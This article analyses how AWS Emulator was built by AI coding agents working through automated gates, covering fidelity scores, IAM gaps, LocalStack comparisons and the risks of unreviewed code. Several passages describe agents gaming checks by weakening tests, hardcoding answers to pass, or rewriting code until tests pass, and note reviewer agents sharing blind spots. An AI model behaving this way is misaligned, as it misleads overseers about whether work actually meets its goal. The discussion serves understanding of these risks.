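The table calls the groups test agents, comparison agents and repair agents.

| Group | What it works from | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Test agents | The API models and real AWS | Fidelity tests that pass on real AWS |
| Comparison agents | The fidelity tests and the current emulator | Reports of where the emulator behaves differently |
| Repair agents | The reports and the emulator's code | Changes to the code, which go to the gates |

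Dividing the work reduces one of the risks in Goldberg's original prompt, that an agent may make a test easier so that its emulator passes. A repair agent has less chance to do this because other agents wrote the test. Amazon could remove the chance entirely by barring repair agents from editing tests. That would be sensible, but it is unclear whether Amazon does it.

In Carlini's C compiler experiment, all the agents ended up fixing the same bug. The comparison agents also help Amazon avoid this, because its repair agents receive problems that other agents have already found and described.

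The reports still need to be grouped by probable cause. A single fault in the code that reads the time could make dozens of tests fail across several services, and if each failure became a separate job, dozens of repair agents would edit the same few lines. The comparison agents are best placed to do the grouping because they see all the failures. They can only guess at the cause from the symptoms, so a repair agent has to find it in the code.

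If a repair agent finds that the emulator is right and the test recorded an unusual reply from AWS, it should send the test back to the test agents to run on AWS again. Changing the emulator to match that reply would add a fault.

### One fault, from failed test to merged fix

The following example is invented, but SQS does behave as described. A program that needs more time to process a message can request a new visibility timeout for it, which SQS counts from the moment of the request. Suppose the emulator instead counts it from when the program first read the message.

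A test agent writes a scenario for this operation. Reader A takes the message "order 17" from a queue with a timeout of 10 seconds. Eight seconds later, A resets the timeout to 10 seconds, which should keep the message hidden until second 18. Reader B tries to read it at second 12. On real AWS, B gets an empty reply, which the test records.

A comparison agent runs the test on the emulator, where B receives "order 17" at second 12. Two other tests fail in a similar way. One extends the timeout twice, and the other extends it for several messages at once. The comparison agent reports the three failures together, with the expected and actual replies.

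A repair agent reads the report and searches the emulator's code for the place that sets the time at which a message reappears. It finds this line:

```
visible_again = time_of_read + new_timeout
```

The agent replaces the time of reading with the current time. It also notices that the emulator needs a similar line for readers who don't choose a timeout and should get the queue's usual one, so it tries to cover both cases at once:

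```
visible_again = now + (new_timeout or queue_timeout)
```

The three failing tests now pass, but the agent has introduced a new bug. In Python, "or" chooses the second value when the first is missing or zero. A program that can't process a message may set the timeout to zero to make the message available again immediately. The new line keeps it hidden for another 10 seconds instead.

An older test that covers this case passed before the change but now fails, so the change fails the fidelity gate and returns to the repair agent. The agent rewrites the line to use the queue's timeout only when the program gave no number at all. All four tests then pass, and the change passes the other gates and joins the main version.

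If the suite had lacked a test with a timeout of zero, the bug would have been merged along with the fix, because the gate can only catch bugs in behaviour that an earlier test covers.

ryanvale considers this procedure more worth copying than the use of agents to write the code. Each change has a stated goal, anyone can reproduce the failure that led to it, and a separate process can check the result. A team of human programmers could work in the same way, and many do.

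### What each gate checks

Radar Digital lists automated checks for build, quality, security and compatibility, while ryanvale lists build, review, security and fidelity. "Compatibility" and "fidelity" evidently mean the same thing here, and "quality" and "review" probably do too.

The build gate checks that the changed code still compiles. This catches misspelled names, missing files and calls to functions that no longer exist. It would not catch the zero timeout error, because that line is valid code.

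The quality gate checks how the code is written. Software teams usually have rules for naming, function length and error handling. A fixed program called a linter can enforce many such rules and gives the same result every time. Other rules need judgement. For example, a repair agent might make a test pass by looking for the words "order 17" and returning a prepared answer. A linter would struggle to detect this, but another AI model reading the change might catch it.

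Amazon seems to use models for at least some of the review. Neagle writes that AWS "built, tested and reviewed" the emulator entirely with AI agents, which is compatible with Goldberg's statement that nobody on the team reviewed the code. A reviewing agent can apply rules that are hard to express as a program. But it may miss the same errors as the agent that wrote the code, especially if both use the same model.

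Coding rules matter even if no person ever reads the code, because later agents have to read it. If ten agents each write their own code to calculate when a message reappears, a fault in the calculation has to be fixed in ten places, and a repair agent may find only some of them.

Security needs its own gate because insecure code can still return correct replies. Security checks commonly look for passwords left in the code, outside libraries with known holes, and risky practices such as running text from a request as a command. Amazon's descriptions don't specify which of these the emulator's gate covers. The emulator runs on developers' own machines, often next to their company's source code, so a hole in it could do real harm even though it holds no customer data.

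The fidelity gate reruns fidelity tests on the changed emulator. It has to check for regressions, meaning tests that passed before the change but fail after it, because requiring every test to pass would have blocked every change. By patricet's account, only 56.5% of the tests passed at launch. Once a test starts to pass, later changes may not break it.

The gate could compare either individual tests or the total score. Suppose a change to shared code fixes 40 S3 tests but breaks five SQS tests. The total rises by 35, so a gate that compared only totals would accept the change, and something would stop working for customers who depend on SQS. A gate that compared individual tests would detect the five new failures and send the change back.

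Comparing individual tests can block correct changes, because some tests fail by chance. An in-memory emulator is more predictable than the real cloud, but a test that waits for a timeout can still fail on a busy machine. If 20,000 tests had to pass and each had a one-in-100,000 chance of failing by chance, about 18% of correct changes would fail at the gate. Repeating a failed test before rejecting the change would remove most of these false alarms.

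### When a change fails or two changes collide

According to Radar Digital, a change that fails a gate goes back for correction. It is not clear how many attempts an agent gets or what happens to a problem that no agent can solve. Some limit would be useful, because Carlini's agents could work unproductively for hours if nothing stopped them.

The number of attempts also affects how far to trust a change that passes. If an agent keeps producing wrong fixes and each has a 2% chance of passing the gates, the chance that one has passed is 2% after one attempt and 18% after ten. The risk should be lower for an agent that learns from each rejection, unless it mainly learns how to satisfy the tests. The share of changes that fail would therefore be one of the most informative numbers Amazon could release.

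Agents working at the same time can also make changes that conflict. One repair agent might rename a function while another writes new code that calls it by the old name. Each change builds on its own, but the build fails when they are combined. Large software projects often handle this with a merge queue, which puts changes in order and tests each one together with those ahead of it. Amazon probably needs something similar. If the agents merged 3,000 changes a day, they would average one about every 29 seconds.

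Running the whole test suite on each change would take a lot of computing. Radar Digital reports tens of thousands of fidelity tests. Running 30,000 tests on each of 3,000 changes a day would mean 90 million test runs. At a tenth of a second each, they would keep about 100 processors busy around the clock, which Amazon could easily provide. But a test that waits for a message to reappear takes several seconds, so the real requirement could be many times higher. Amazon could test several changes together, or run only the SQS tests when a change affects only SQS. Running fewer tests takes less computing but can miss a fault that a change to shared code causes elsewhere.

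### The scale of the work

Goldberg writes in a post that thousands of agents work on the emulator. According to Radar Digital's account of the same post, hundreds work at the same time, and the system can resolve thousands of issues a day.

The counts of thousands and hundreds of agents probably differ because of how long an agent lasts. In the compiler experiment, sixteen agents working at a time ran nearly 2,000 sessions in total. If Amazon counts each new session as an agent, hundreds working at a time would add up to thousands within days. The number working at once better measures the size of the operation.

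If 300 agents resolved 3,000 issues a day, each would resolve ten on average, or about one every two and a half hours. That pace is believable, since many issues could be as small as one missing field in a reply. The 300 include agents that write and run tests, so the repair agents would have to work faster than that.

The published scores allow a rough check on this claim. patricet reports that the emulator's pass rate on fidelity tests rose from 56.5% to 69.4% in the five days after the launch. In a suite of 30,000 tests, that would mean about 3,900 more passing tests, or fewer than 800 a day. Repairing 2,000 tests a day would produce the same rise only in a suite of nearly 80,000 tests.

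Several things could explain the gap. The test agents keep adding tests, and a new test for something the emulator can't yet do lowers the score, so the score may understate the repairs. One test may also fail for several reasons, each needing its own fix. And "can resolve" may describe a good day rather than an average one. The claim could therefore be true, but the score is more useful to customers because it shows how much of the tested behaviour works.

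patricet also saw a change directly. ElastiCache, the AWS service for keeping frequently used data in fast memory, gained an engine for Redis, a popular program of that type, between patricet's two test runs. A human team can add a feature in a few days too, but the simultaneous rise in the score suggests that work was going on in many places at once.

### What it may have cost

Amazon does not appear to have published how much the work cost, which models the agents used or how many changes failed. Kiro built the prototype, but that does not establish which model it used or whether the later agents used the same one.

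The compiler experiment cost about $90 per agent per day. As a very rough estimate, 300 agents at that rate would cost about $27,000 a day, or nearly $10 million a year. With 3,000 issues resolved a day, each issue would cost about $9, far less than an hour of a programmer's time.

The true figure could be several times higher or lower. Amazon may use cheaper models, and because it runs its own data centres, it does not have to pay what an outside customer would. But the fidelity tests use real AWS resources, which the compiler experiment did not need. The number of agents probably grew during the project, so multiplying the current daily cost by nine months would overstate the total.

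The estimate shows why a smaller company would struggle to copy the method at this scale. A volunteer project such as MiniStack could afford a few agents, but not hundreds running every day, and it would also have to pay AWS for the tests.

### What outsiders can check

AWS keeps the emulator in a public GitHub repository, aws/aws-emulator. Radar Digital notes that it includes the tests as well as the code. An outsider can therefore run a fidelity test on the emulator and, with an AWS account, on the real cloud. If the test fails on AWS, either the test is wrong or AWS has changed. Tests that outsiders can run are stronger evidence than a score alone, because readers do not have to trust Amazon's test runs.

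Makers of other emulators can use the tests too. In an AWS announcement quoted by Neagle, Waldemar Hummer of LocalStack says he hopes the companies will work together on "open testing standards". A shared suite would let developers compare how emulators behave, which they can't do from the makers' counts of services and operations.

The repository is less helpful for checking who wrote the code. Git, the system that records changes on GitHub, stores a name with each change, but whoever submits the change can choose the name. A change under an agent's name could contain lines that a person typed, and an engineer could submit an agent's work. Readers therefore have to take Amazon's word that no one on the team wrote or reviewed any code. The changes came fast enough that agents plausibly did most of the work, but people could still have made occasional edits.

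### What people did

Some reports of the launch give the agents more credit than Amazon does. Wheatley writes that agents designed and wrote the emulator, but Goldberg says people chose the goal, wrote the first prompt and built the guardrails. Radar Digital similarly reports that people set the specifications, development rules and checks instead of reading individual lines of code.

These decisions, from holding everything in memory to treating real AWS as correct, shaped much of the result. People also had to decide that the emulator was ready to release when it still failed more than 40% of its own tests. That decision depended on whether an incomplete emulator would be useful to customers, which no gate could check.

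The agents also depended on the human work that had gone into the API models and AWS itself. A team using agents to build something new would have to write its own specification and would have no finished system to compare the result with.

Engineers aren't allowed to write code, so if a customer reports that a message reappears too early, the engineer can have the test agents add a scenario that exposes the fault for the repair agents to fix. If the same kind of fault keeps coming back, the engineer can change the instructions or tighten a gate, which can also prevent similar faults in other services. Working through the agents is slower than editing the code for one simple bug, but the new test also guards against the bug's return.

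The process isn't always smooth. Goldberg reports swearing at AI agents this year "more times than I care to admit", which suggests that people were watching at least some of their work closely.

It is unclear how much of the gates' code people wrote. Goldberg credits the team with building the guardrails, but an engineer can build a gate by telling an agent what to check. A mistake in a gate would matter more than one in the emulator, because if a gate recorded a failed test as passed, every later change could break the same behaviour without anyone noticing.

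## What the emulator imitates and how well

The agents wrote the emulator as a single Rust program that answers requests at an address on the developer's own machine. It leaves out some parts of AWS entirely. For the rest, Amazon publishes scores showing how often it behaves like the real cloud.

### Installing and starting it

AWS offers Linux packages in RPM and Debian formats, for both Intel-type and Arm processors. Mac and Windows users get only a short Dockerfile, a set of instructions Docker follows to build the program's image on their own machine. Le Fil IA's *AWS publie en open source un émulateur pour tester en local* (2026), an AI-written French summary of InfoQ's report, adds that developer Yurii Serhiichuk has since published a ready-made image and an add-on that starts the emulator in GitHub's automated tests. People who use his image don't have to build their own, but they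 have to trust Serhiichuk as well as Amazon.

Solovei (2026), in *Testing Terraform with AWS Emulator*, built the image the day after the release, and it took up 1.24 gigabytes. When the emulator started, it logged a warning that other machines on the network could send it requests. Solovei had also switched off the check on who sends a request, so anyone who could reach the emulator could have used it and spoiled a test, though they could not have damaged anything on AWS.

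Human Coders News' *AWS Emulator, un émulateur local des API AWS pour tester sans compte* (2026) describes an embedded mode for tests written in Rust, in which the emulator runs inside the test program. Because each test program has its own emulator, many can run at once without one deleting a queue that another is using. Coding agents get a "skill", a set of written instructions for starting the emulator and checking a project against Amazon's fidelity tests.

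### One request from start to finish

An online shop's application might store each invoice as a file in S3, using an AWS operation called PutObject. To test this locally, the developer starts the emulator, which accepts requests at https://127.0.0.1:9297. Every computer uses the address 127.0.0.1 to reach itself, and 9297 is the port number, which identifies the running program that should get the request.

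The emulator creates its own credentials and saves them in a folder on the machine. The access keys start with the word EMULATOR so that nobody can mistake them for real ones, according to *The Cloud Now Fits On Your Hard Drive* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post apparently written by an AI agent. If a wrong setting makes the application send a request to the real AWS, AWS refuses it because it does not recognise the key.

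The developer then puts the emulator's address in AWS_ENDPOINT_URL, an environment variable (a setting that programs read when they start). AWS's development kits send their requests to that address. The application also has to accept the emulator's certificate, the file that proves a website's identity on an encrypted connection. The emulator makes this certificate itself, so other programs do not trust it automatically, but the emulator saves a copy that the developer can set them to trust.

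When the application calls PutObject, the development kit turns the call into a web request and signs it with a code computed from the request's contents and the secret key. In the check that Solovei switched off, the emulator uses the same key to repeat the calculation and compares the two codes.

Next, the emulator identifies the operation the application is requesting, using the API models' description of each request. In S3, a PUT request to an address with a bucket and a file name means PutObject, and a GET request to the same address means GetObject. The emulator then runs its own code for the operation. For PutObject, that code looks for the bucket in memory, stores the invoice there and reports success. If the developer forgot to create the bucket, the application should get the same NoSuchBucket error that S3 would return. A later GetObject finds the invoice because the emulator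 still has it in memory.

If an application calls an operation the agents have not built yet, it gets the 501 error, and the developer knows at once that the emulator is the cause. The developer gets no such warning when an operation exists but behaves differently from AWS.

### What the emulator leaves out

Before AWS stores the invoice, it uses the signature to identify who sent the request, and IAM then decides whether that user may store files in that bucket. The emulator checks the signature but doesn't apply IAM policies or the policies that owners attach to individual resources such as a bucket.

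This can hide permissions that are too strict or too loose. If the shop's application is allowed to store invoices but not delete them, a new feature that deletes old invoices will work on the emulator but fail on AWS. If a policy mistakenly lets anyone on the internet read the invoices, no test on the emulator will reveal it. The second mistake is worse because the application works normally while the data leaks.

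Each emulator also imitates only one account in one region (a group of AWS data centres in one part of the world). Many companies keep separate accounts for different teams, or copy important data to a second region in case the first one fails. A developer can run several emulators side by side, but EconoTimes reports that the program does not model behaviour across accounts or regions. A developer therefore needs the real cloud to test whether the shop could continue from Frankfurt after a failure in Ireland.

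The emulator loses all its data when it stops. This helps most automated tests, since each run starts clean, but it is a nuisance for developers who have to reload their sample data. It also rules out testing whether data survives a crash. Memory limits how much data a test can use, and Solovei mentions that AWS's instructions suggest giving the container two gigabytes. Le Fil IA says AWS has not proven the emulator for long runs or heavy loads.

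Coverage also depends on what a test does with a service. AWS describes the emulator as strongest on the control plane, the operations that create and configure resources, such as setting up a database. AWS says coverage is less even on the data plane, the operations that use those resources, such as looking up a customer in the database.

An emulator can imitate the creation of a database by remembering a name and some settings, but to imitate its use, it needs a working database. The emulator's version of the caching service ElastiCache presumably moved to this harder kind of imitation when it gained a Redis engine in the first days after the release. Antithesis hopes customers will be able to test rented servers, native Lambda functions and clusters of containers in future, which suggests that the emulator can't yet run them as AWS does.

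### The fidelity score

The fidelity score is the number of fidelity tests the emulator passes divided by the number run. A test passes only if every call in it matches AWS, so one wrong error message in a ten-call scenario fails the whole test.

The score was 56.5% at launch, according to patricet. *AWS veröffentlicht einen Emulator für lokale Cloud-Tests* (Dobler, 2026) also gives 56% the day after the release. Five days after the launch, the score had risen to 69.4%. It probably didn't keep rising at that pace, which would have taken it to 100% before the end of November, because the last faults in a program are usually harder to fix than the first. By early December the 69.4% figure was almost three weeks old, and the current score could differ considerably. AWS publishes scores for each service with every release.

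The scores also vary widely between services. By independent developer Josh Builds's count, about two in three tests passed for S3, SQS and the database DynamoDB, but fewer than one in five for CloudFormation. Le Fil IA took these numbers from InfoQ, so they are less certain than the overall score. Still, S3, SQS and DynamoDB are among the most popular services, so it is surprising that they did no better than the average a few days later.

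CloudFormation is AWS's tool for creating many resources from one written description. The emulator's version may do badly because a test of it can involve several other services, and a fault in any of them can fail the test. If a test created ten resources and each had an independent 85% chance of matching AWS, all ten would match only about 20% of the time.

The score can also rise or fall when nobody changes the emulator, because agents change the test suite too. The numbers below are invented, except for the starting percentage.

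| Change to the tests | Tests passed | Tests run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,940 | 10,000 | 69.4% |
| Agents add 1,000 tests, of which 200 pass | 7,140 | 11,000 | 64.9% |
| Agents remove 500 failing tests | 6,940 | 9,500 | 73.1% |

The emulator is the same program in all three rows. The drop in the second row would even be good news, since the added tests reveal 800 more things for the agents to fix. Removing failing tests can also be legitimate, for instance if changes to AWS have made them out of date.

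An outsider can separate the two effects because the tests are public and AWS keeps a version for each release. Running the launch tests on a newer emulator shows how much the program itself has improved. At least part of the rise in November was probably real improvement, given the new Redis engine.

A single overall score also gives the most weight to the services with the most tests. For a company that uses only S3 and SQS, the scores for those two services are more useful than the overall score.

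### One developer's trial

Patrice Troutaud tried the emulator on a small but complete application, first with AWS's command-line tool and then with Terraform. Of 72 checks, 66 (92%) passed. Terraform "still hits a wall", according to the title of Troutaud's post.

The post, which patricet labels "AI-assisted", is one person's account of one application. Another application would use different operations and might do much better or worse. Six failed checks also do not necessarily mean six faults in the emulator. If the emulator creates a queue incorrectly, every later check that uses the queue can fail too. The checks themselves can also be wrong.

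The pass rate is much higher than the 69.4% the emulator scored on Amazon's tests at about the same time. A small application probably uses mostly common operations, while Amazon's suite covers more than 200 services and includes features the agents have not built yet. The fidelity tests may also be stricter. A wrong word in an error message does not affect an application that only checks whether a request failed.

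Solovei had more success with Terraform. Its "plan" command lists proposed changes, and "apply" makes them. A plan can look correct and still fail when applied, for example because a bucket's name is already taken. Solovei wanted to catch such failures by applying changes to the emulator first. The emulator created all 15 resources in the example, including a virtual network, a Lambda function, a schedule and an alarm.

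To make this work, Solovei configured Terraform to skip the certificate check and several account checks, and entered the emulator's address for each of eight services. S3 normally gives each bucket its own address, but the emulator uses one address for everything, so Terraform had to put bucket names elsewhere in the request.

The two results are compatible, because support for Terraform varies by service. Terraform also requires more of an emulator than typing commands by hand does. After creating a bucket, Terraform reads back many of its settings, including ones the developer never chose, and compares them with the description. One missing operation or field can stop it, while a developer who creates the same bucket by hand may never request those settings.

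A successful apply shows only that the emulator accepted the requests and gave replies that Terraform could use. The schedule might still start the Lambda function at the wrong time, or the function might not run correctly. Solovei also found that the emulator's log did not show which requests it had received, which makes a failure harder to trace.

Based on the trial, patricet recommends adopting the emulator now for everyday integration tests, which check that the parts of an application work together, but not yet for recreating a complete infrastructure. Solovei's result suggests that this advice is somewhat too cautious for small setups.

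### From a score to a working application

It is tempting to turn these percentages into the chance that an application will work. If each operation had a 69.4% chance of matching AWS, and an application used five operations that matched or failed independently of each other, the chance that all five matched would be

0.694 × 0.694 × 0.694 × 0.694 × 0.694 ≈ 0.16,

or 16%. With patricet's 66 out of 72, the same calculation gives about 65%. With 30 operations instead of five, even patricet's rate leaves only a 7% chance.

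None of these figures predicts how well a real application will work on the emulator. The 69.4% is a share of tests, and a test usually contains several calls. If every test had five calls that matched independently, 93% of the calls would have to match for 69.4% of the tests to pass. An application with five such calls would then have a 69% chance of all of them matching. Treating 69.4% as the share of calls that match would wrongly put that chance at 16%. The tests vary in length, so this is only an illustration.

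Faults also cluster in certain services, as the scores for CloudFormation and S3 show, so they are not independent. If half of all services matched AWS perfectly and the other half matched in only 38.8% of operations, the average would still be 69.4%. An application using five operations from the first half would always work, while one using five from the second half would work less than 1% of the time. If applications were split evenly between these two kinds, about half would work.

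Developers also use some operations far more often than others, so one failed test on reading from a queue could affect thousands of applications, while hundreds of failed tests on rarely used settings could leave most applications unaffected. And an application can depend on behaviour that no test covers, so it might not work on the emulator even if the emulator passed every test.

A test on a real application is better evidence of how well the emulator works than any of this arithmetic. Antithesis had the coding agent Kiro test lakeFS, which tracks versions of large data sets and relies on S3 and DynamoDB. Using the emulator and Antithesis's own tools, Kiro found several bugs in lakeFS, including one that lost data. Another could damage the original when a user copied a change from one version of the data to another. The lakeFS developers had already found and fixed that bug on their own,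 so it was a real bug in lakeFS and not just a fault in the emulator.

Antithesis had a commercial reason to choose an example that worked, but the trial shows that the emulator imitates two major services well enough to expose real bugs. The number of bugs the emulator hid is unknown, because finding out would require running the same tests on AWS.

### How LocalStack compares itself

In LocalStack's reply to the release, Neagle describes Amazon's program as focused on running AWS services locally and LocalStack's as a wider platform that connects to code editors and tools such as Terraform. Neagle also writes that the two are built differently and that the better choice depends on which services a developer needs.

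| | AWS Emulator | LocalStack |
|---|---|---|
| AWS services listed | More than 200 | More than 100 |
| IAM policies | Does not apply them | Can apply them |
| Data after a stop | Lost | Users can save and share it |
| Other platforms | None | Azure and Snowflake |
| Cost | Free, without an account | Needs an account, and free only for non-commercial use |

The difference in IAM is probably the most important one for developers who use only AWS. LocalStack's *IAM Policy Simulator* describes a tool that reports whether a user's policies would allow an action, forbid it outright, or block it because no policy permits it. The shop's developer could use it to discover before release that the application isn't allowed to delete invoices. LocalStack's *Identity and Access Management (IAM)* lists 151 of the service's 180 operations as implemented, but LocalStack's policy decisions could still differ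 from those of AWS.

Saved data matters more to teams. LocalStack sells a feature called Cloud Pods that stores everything a developer has created and lets colleagues load it. For example, one person can prepare a set of sample orders for the rest of the team to start from.

LocalStack has a commercial interest in the comparison, but Amazon's documentation confirms that Amazon's emulator lacks IAM checks and keeps data only in memory. LocalStack's claim that its own imitation is accurate still depends on its word. Amazon's public fidelity tests could check that claim, although they would favour Amazon's emulator, because Amazon's agents have been working to pass them.

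Vizard (2026), in *LocalStack Adds Additional AWS Services to Emulation Platform for Developers*, reported on 3 December that LocalStack was adding more AWS services to its emulator so that developers could build and test AI agent applications on their own machines.

### Which tests still need AWS

The emulator can already replace the real cloud for many tests of an application's own logic, as long as the tests use operations it imitates well. The shop can check that its application stores an invoice and reads it back, takes orders from a queue and deletes them when it has finished, and handles a missing bucket. According to patricet, the emulator answers such requests in milliseconds.

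Tests of permissions still need AWS, or at least an emulator that applies IAM policies. Tests that involve several accounts or regions, and tests of speed or heavy use, also need AWS. Response times on a laptop can't be used to predict how long customers will wait for a service in a distant data centre. Teams should also test a complete CloudFormation or Terraform deployment on AWS before release, even if the emulator accepted it.

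Some tests on the emulator need care. AWS writes in its weekly roundup that developers can learn a lot about an application from a second delivery of the same message, and that the emulator moves "part of that work" to the developer's machine. The emulator may never deliver a message twice by itself, but the developer can send the same order twice. This works if the shop recognises duplicates by their order number. If it uses the identifier that SQS gives each message, the test is misleading, because the two copies have different identifiers, whereas a true second delivery has the same one.

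A team that is unsure about a test can run it once on the emulator and once on AWS, which mostly means changing the address and the credentials. If the results match, the team can use the emulator for daily work and repeat the test on AWS before each release. If they differ, the test should stay on AWS until a later version of the emulator gives the same result.

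## Releasing code that no person has reviewed

Developers who install AWS Emulator run code that, according to Amazon, nobody on the team behind it has reviewed. Many software companies require a second programmer to read each change before it joins the main version. Amazon left out this step for the emulator, although it had previously presented its agents as working this way. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December 2025 that Amazon's agent Kiro would submit its work as pull requests, proposed changes that a developer can accept or refuse, so that the developer stayed in control.

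### Why Amazon trusts the code

Goldberg attributes this to the guardrails, which let the agents work alone and gave the team grounds to trust the result. Customers cannot see the guardrails at work, but patricet points out that they can see the public tests and the scores published with every release, so they don't have to trust the author.

The pace of the work is another argument for skipping human review. Hermes repeats the programmer Simon Willison's count of 29,684 commits (saved changes) in the project's first three weeks, or about one a minute. At five minutes each, reading them would take almost 2,500 hours, or three weeks of full-time work for about 21 people. Amazon could afford that, so the volume alone did not rule out human review. But five minutes is short for an unfamiliar change, and hundreds of agents would keep editing the surrounding code while each change waited for a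 reader.

According to Sivasubramanian, a small team could build the simulation for Alf, the lock service, by hand because it had to copy the surroundings of only one system. Doing the same for more than 200 services would take years, and agents write code faster than any team can check it.

Checking code has become the bottleneck, so Sivasubramanian wants agents to build the test environments too. The engineer's job then moves from writing and reading code to specifying behaviour and building ways to check it.

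The history of Alf supports the part of this argument about testing. But Alf's engineers understood their own design as well as testing it, so their experience does not show that a good test environment makes reading the code unnecessary.

Willison, who publishes a newsletter as simonw, takes a similar view of the job, but with more unease. *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they’ve built* argues that a software engineer's job is to deliver code that works and to prove to themselves and others that it does. Willison thinks automatic tests help, but someone still has to try the program out. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison admits to no longer reading every line that agents write, even for serious products, because the agents have become so reliable at routine tasks. Willison feels guilty about this and asks, "is it really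 responsible for me to use this in production?"

Willison (2026) was asked on a podcast in November whether companies will still need experienced engineers, and pointed to knowing what can be built, what is worth building and which trade-offs to accept. The emulator's team made several decisions of this kind, including keeping all data in memory. But some trade-offs are visible only in the code, and a team that never reads the code leaves those decisions to the agents.

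### What a reader of the code might notice

Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified the defects that professional programmers and students found when they read code. About 75% made the software harder to understand or change without affecting its visible behaviour. Fidelity tests check only visible behaviour, so they cannot replace this part of a reviewer's work.

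The table gives invented examples of four faults that a careful reader might catch in an emulator of S3.

| Fault | Example | Check that could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Security hole | A request can make the program write a file anywhere on the disk | A security scanner, or an agent that tries to attack the change |
| Needless complexity | Hundreds of lines of special cases do the work of one rule | A linter for length and repetition, or a reviewing agent for the design |
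| Hidden assumption | The code expects only English letters in file names | A fidelity test with names in other alphabets |
| Right answer for the wrong reason | A request to list one bucket returns every file in memory | A fidelity test with two buckets, or a reviewing agent |

All four examples are valid code, so they would pass the build gate, and they could also pass a large suite of fidelity tests. If every test of the listing operation creates one bucket, stores an invoice in it and lists the contents, the faulty emulator gives the same reply as AWS every time. A person who read the code would see that it never checks the bucket's name. Coding agents also sometimes write code that passes a test without doing what the test was meant to check.

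Amazon's fidelity tests are good at confirming a fault like this, but only once someone suspects it. A test agent can then write a scenario with two buckets, or with file names in other alphabets, and run it on AWS to settle the question.

At Amazon, other agents do most of the reviewing. The day after the launch, Pogorelec reported that agents review every change for coding standards, security and fidelity before it can be merged into the main code. According to Hermes, the security agents act as adversaries and look for ways to break the code. An agent can read every line of every change without getting tired, which few human reviewers can do at one change a minute.

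Whether several agents are safer than one depends on how different their mistakes are. Suppose a reviewing agent misses one security hole in five. Two agents would together miss one in 25 if their mistakes were independent. If they run on the same model and overlook the same things, they still miss one in five. The analyst Holger Mueller, quoted in Tech Brew's *a vibe check for ai coding* (2026), makes a similar point about the whole industry. If the big cloud companies all rely on the same AI coding platform, he says, its errors could spread to all of them.

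Needless complexity is the hardest of the four to check automatically, because AWS provides no correct answer to compare with. The emulator may behave exactly like S3 while its code becomes harder for agents to change. From outside, the signs would be slower progress and more regressions, as happened with Carlini's agents near the end of the compiler experiment. The emulator's score rose quickly in its first five days, but that is too short to reveal a problem that builds up over months.

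### Studies of AI-written code

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has compared automatic tests with the judgement of experienced programmers. For *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), it gave 18 real tasks from large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests in 38% of cases, but none of the passing changes that METR reviewed could be merged without further work. They lacked tests or documentation, broke formatting rules or were poorly written. METR estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes on average to fix a passing change.

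For a larger 2026 study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR had maintainers of three open-source projects review changes that agents wrote between 2024 and 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for maintainers sometimes rejecting good human code.

Both results suggest that passing tests is much easier than satisfying a reviewer, but they apply only loosely to the emulator. The models are now old, and the agents couldn't respond to criticism, whereas Amazon's gates send a faulty change back. The gates also check for violations of coding standards, a common reason for rejection in METR's studies, but an agent can correct only the faults that the gates report.

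Veracode's *2025 GenAI Code Security Report* describes a test of more than 100 models on 80 short coding tasks. Each task could be completed either safely or with a well-known type of security flaw, and the models' code had the flaw 45% of the time. Newer and larger models did no better than older ones. Veracode sells tools that find such flaws, and it picked tasks in which a flaw was possible, so ordinary code should contain fewer. The models also wrote their code without a later security check. The results therefore show why agents need a security gate, but they can't be used to estimate how many flaws get through Amazon's.

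These studies also do not show how well people would have done at the same tasks. Mueller told Tech Brew, which was reporting on outages at Amazon in March, that "the bar for AI code is the human error rate." By that standard, Amazon only has to show that its gates catch about as much as human reviewers would.

Outsiders could test this because the emulator's code is public. Experienced programmers could read a random sample of merged changes and count the serious faults that the gates had missed. If they read 300 changes and found none, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of changes contained a serious fault they could recognise. But 1% of the 29,684 commits is still almost 300. A convincing result would need a larger sample or a more targeted one, such as all the code that handles files and network requests.

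### Why faults matter less in a test tool

In guidance on its security blog, AWS recommends matching the amount of human review to the risk. Automatic checks alone may be enough for many low-risk changes, while riskier ones should have to wait for a person to review them.

By this rule, a local emulator is a sensible place to try skipping human review. A file lost by the real S3 may be gone for good, while a file lost by the emulator is only test data that would have disappeared anyway when the program stopped. A fault in a live service can affect all its customers within minutes, but a developer can keep using an old version of the emulator until a better one comes out. The emulator also holds no real AWS credentials, and a cautious team tests its application on AWS before customers use it.

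The harm that remains depends on which way the emulator is wrong. If it rejects a correct request, the developer's test fails and someone wastes time looking for the cause. If it accepts a request that AWS would reject, the test passes, so nobody has a reason to look, and the bug in the application can reach customers if later tests also miss it. For example, an emulator that ignores the bucket's name would hide a bug that makes an online shop store invoices in the wrong bucket.

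When the emulator passes code that would fail on AWS, every team using that version gets the same false pass. A shared emulator can therefore hide the same kind of bug in thousands of applications at once, whereas human testers' mistakes vary from company to company. Publishing the scores for each service helps teams see where false results are more likely.

Coding agents make both kinds of error more serious. A programmer who knows S3 may be suspicious of a strange error and check the manual, but an agent told to make the tests pass may change the application until they do. If the emulator wrongly rejects correct code, the agent can replace it with code that works only on the emulator. At a company that has also stopped reviewing its agents' code, no person would see the mistake before the application ran on AWS. This is a good reason to keep a test environment on the real cloud, and patricet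 also advises using the emulator alongside one.

### Security flaws on developers' machines

A security flaw in the emulator could do more damage than a wrong reply. Developers' machines often hold source code, passwords and keys to other systems, and an attacker who took over the emulator might reach them.

Intruder's *CVE-2025-65200* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind in LocalStack 4.9.2, with a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. LocalStack had a page for deploying CloudFormation templates, which are written descriptions of resources, and the page could load a template from a web address. An attacker could put crafted content at that address, and LocalStack would run it inside its Docker container. The attacker needed no password, but did need a user to do something, such as open a link. The public record of the flaw appeared on 22 October 2026, although it links to a write-up dated December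 2025.

Human engineers built LocalStack over many years in a public project, and it still had the flaw. The container limited the damage, because code inside it cannot normally reach the rest of the machine. AWS Emulator has the same protection on macOS and Windows, where it runs in Docker. The Linux package runs as an ordinary program, so an attacker who exploited a similar flaw could probably read whatever the developer's account can read.

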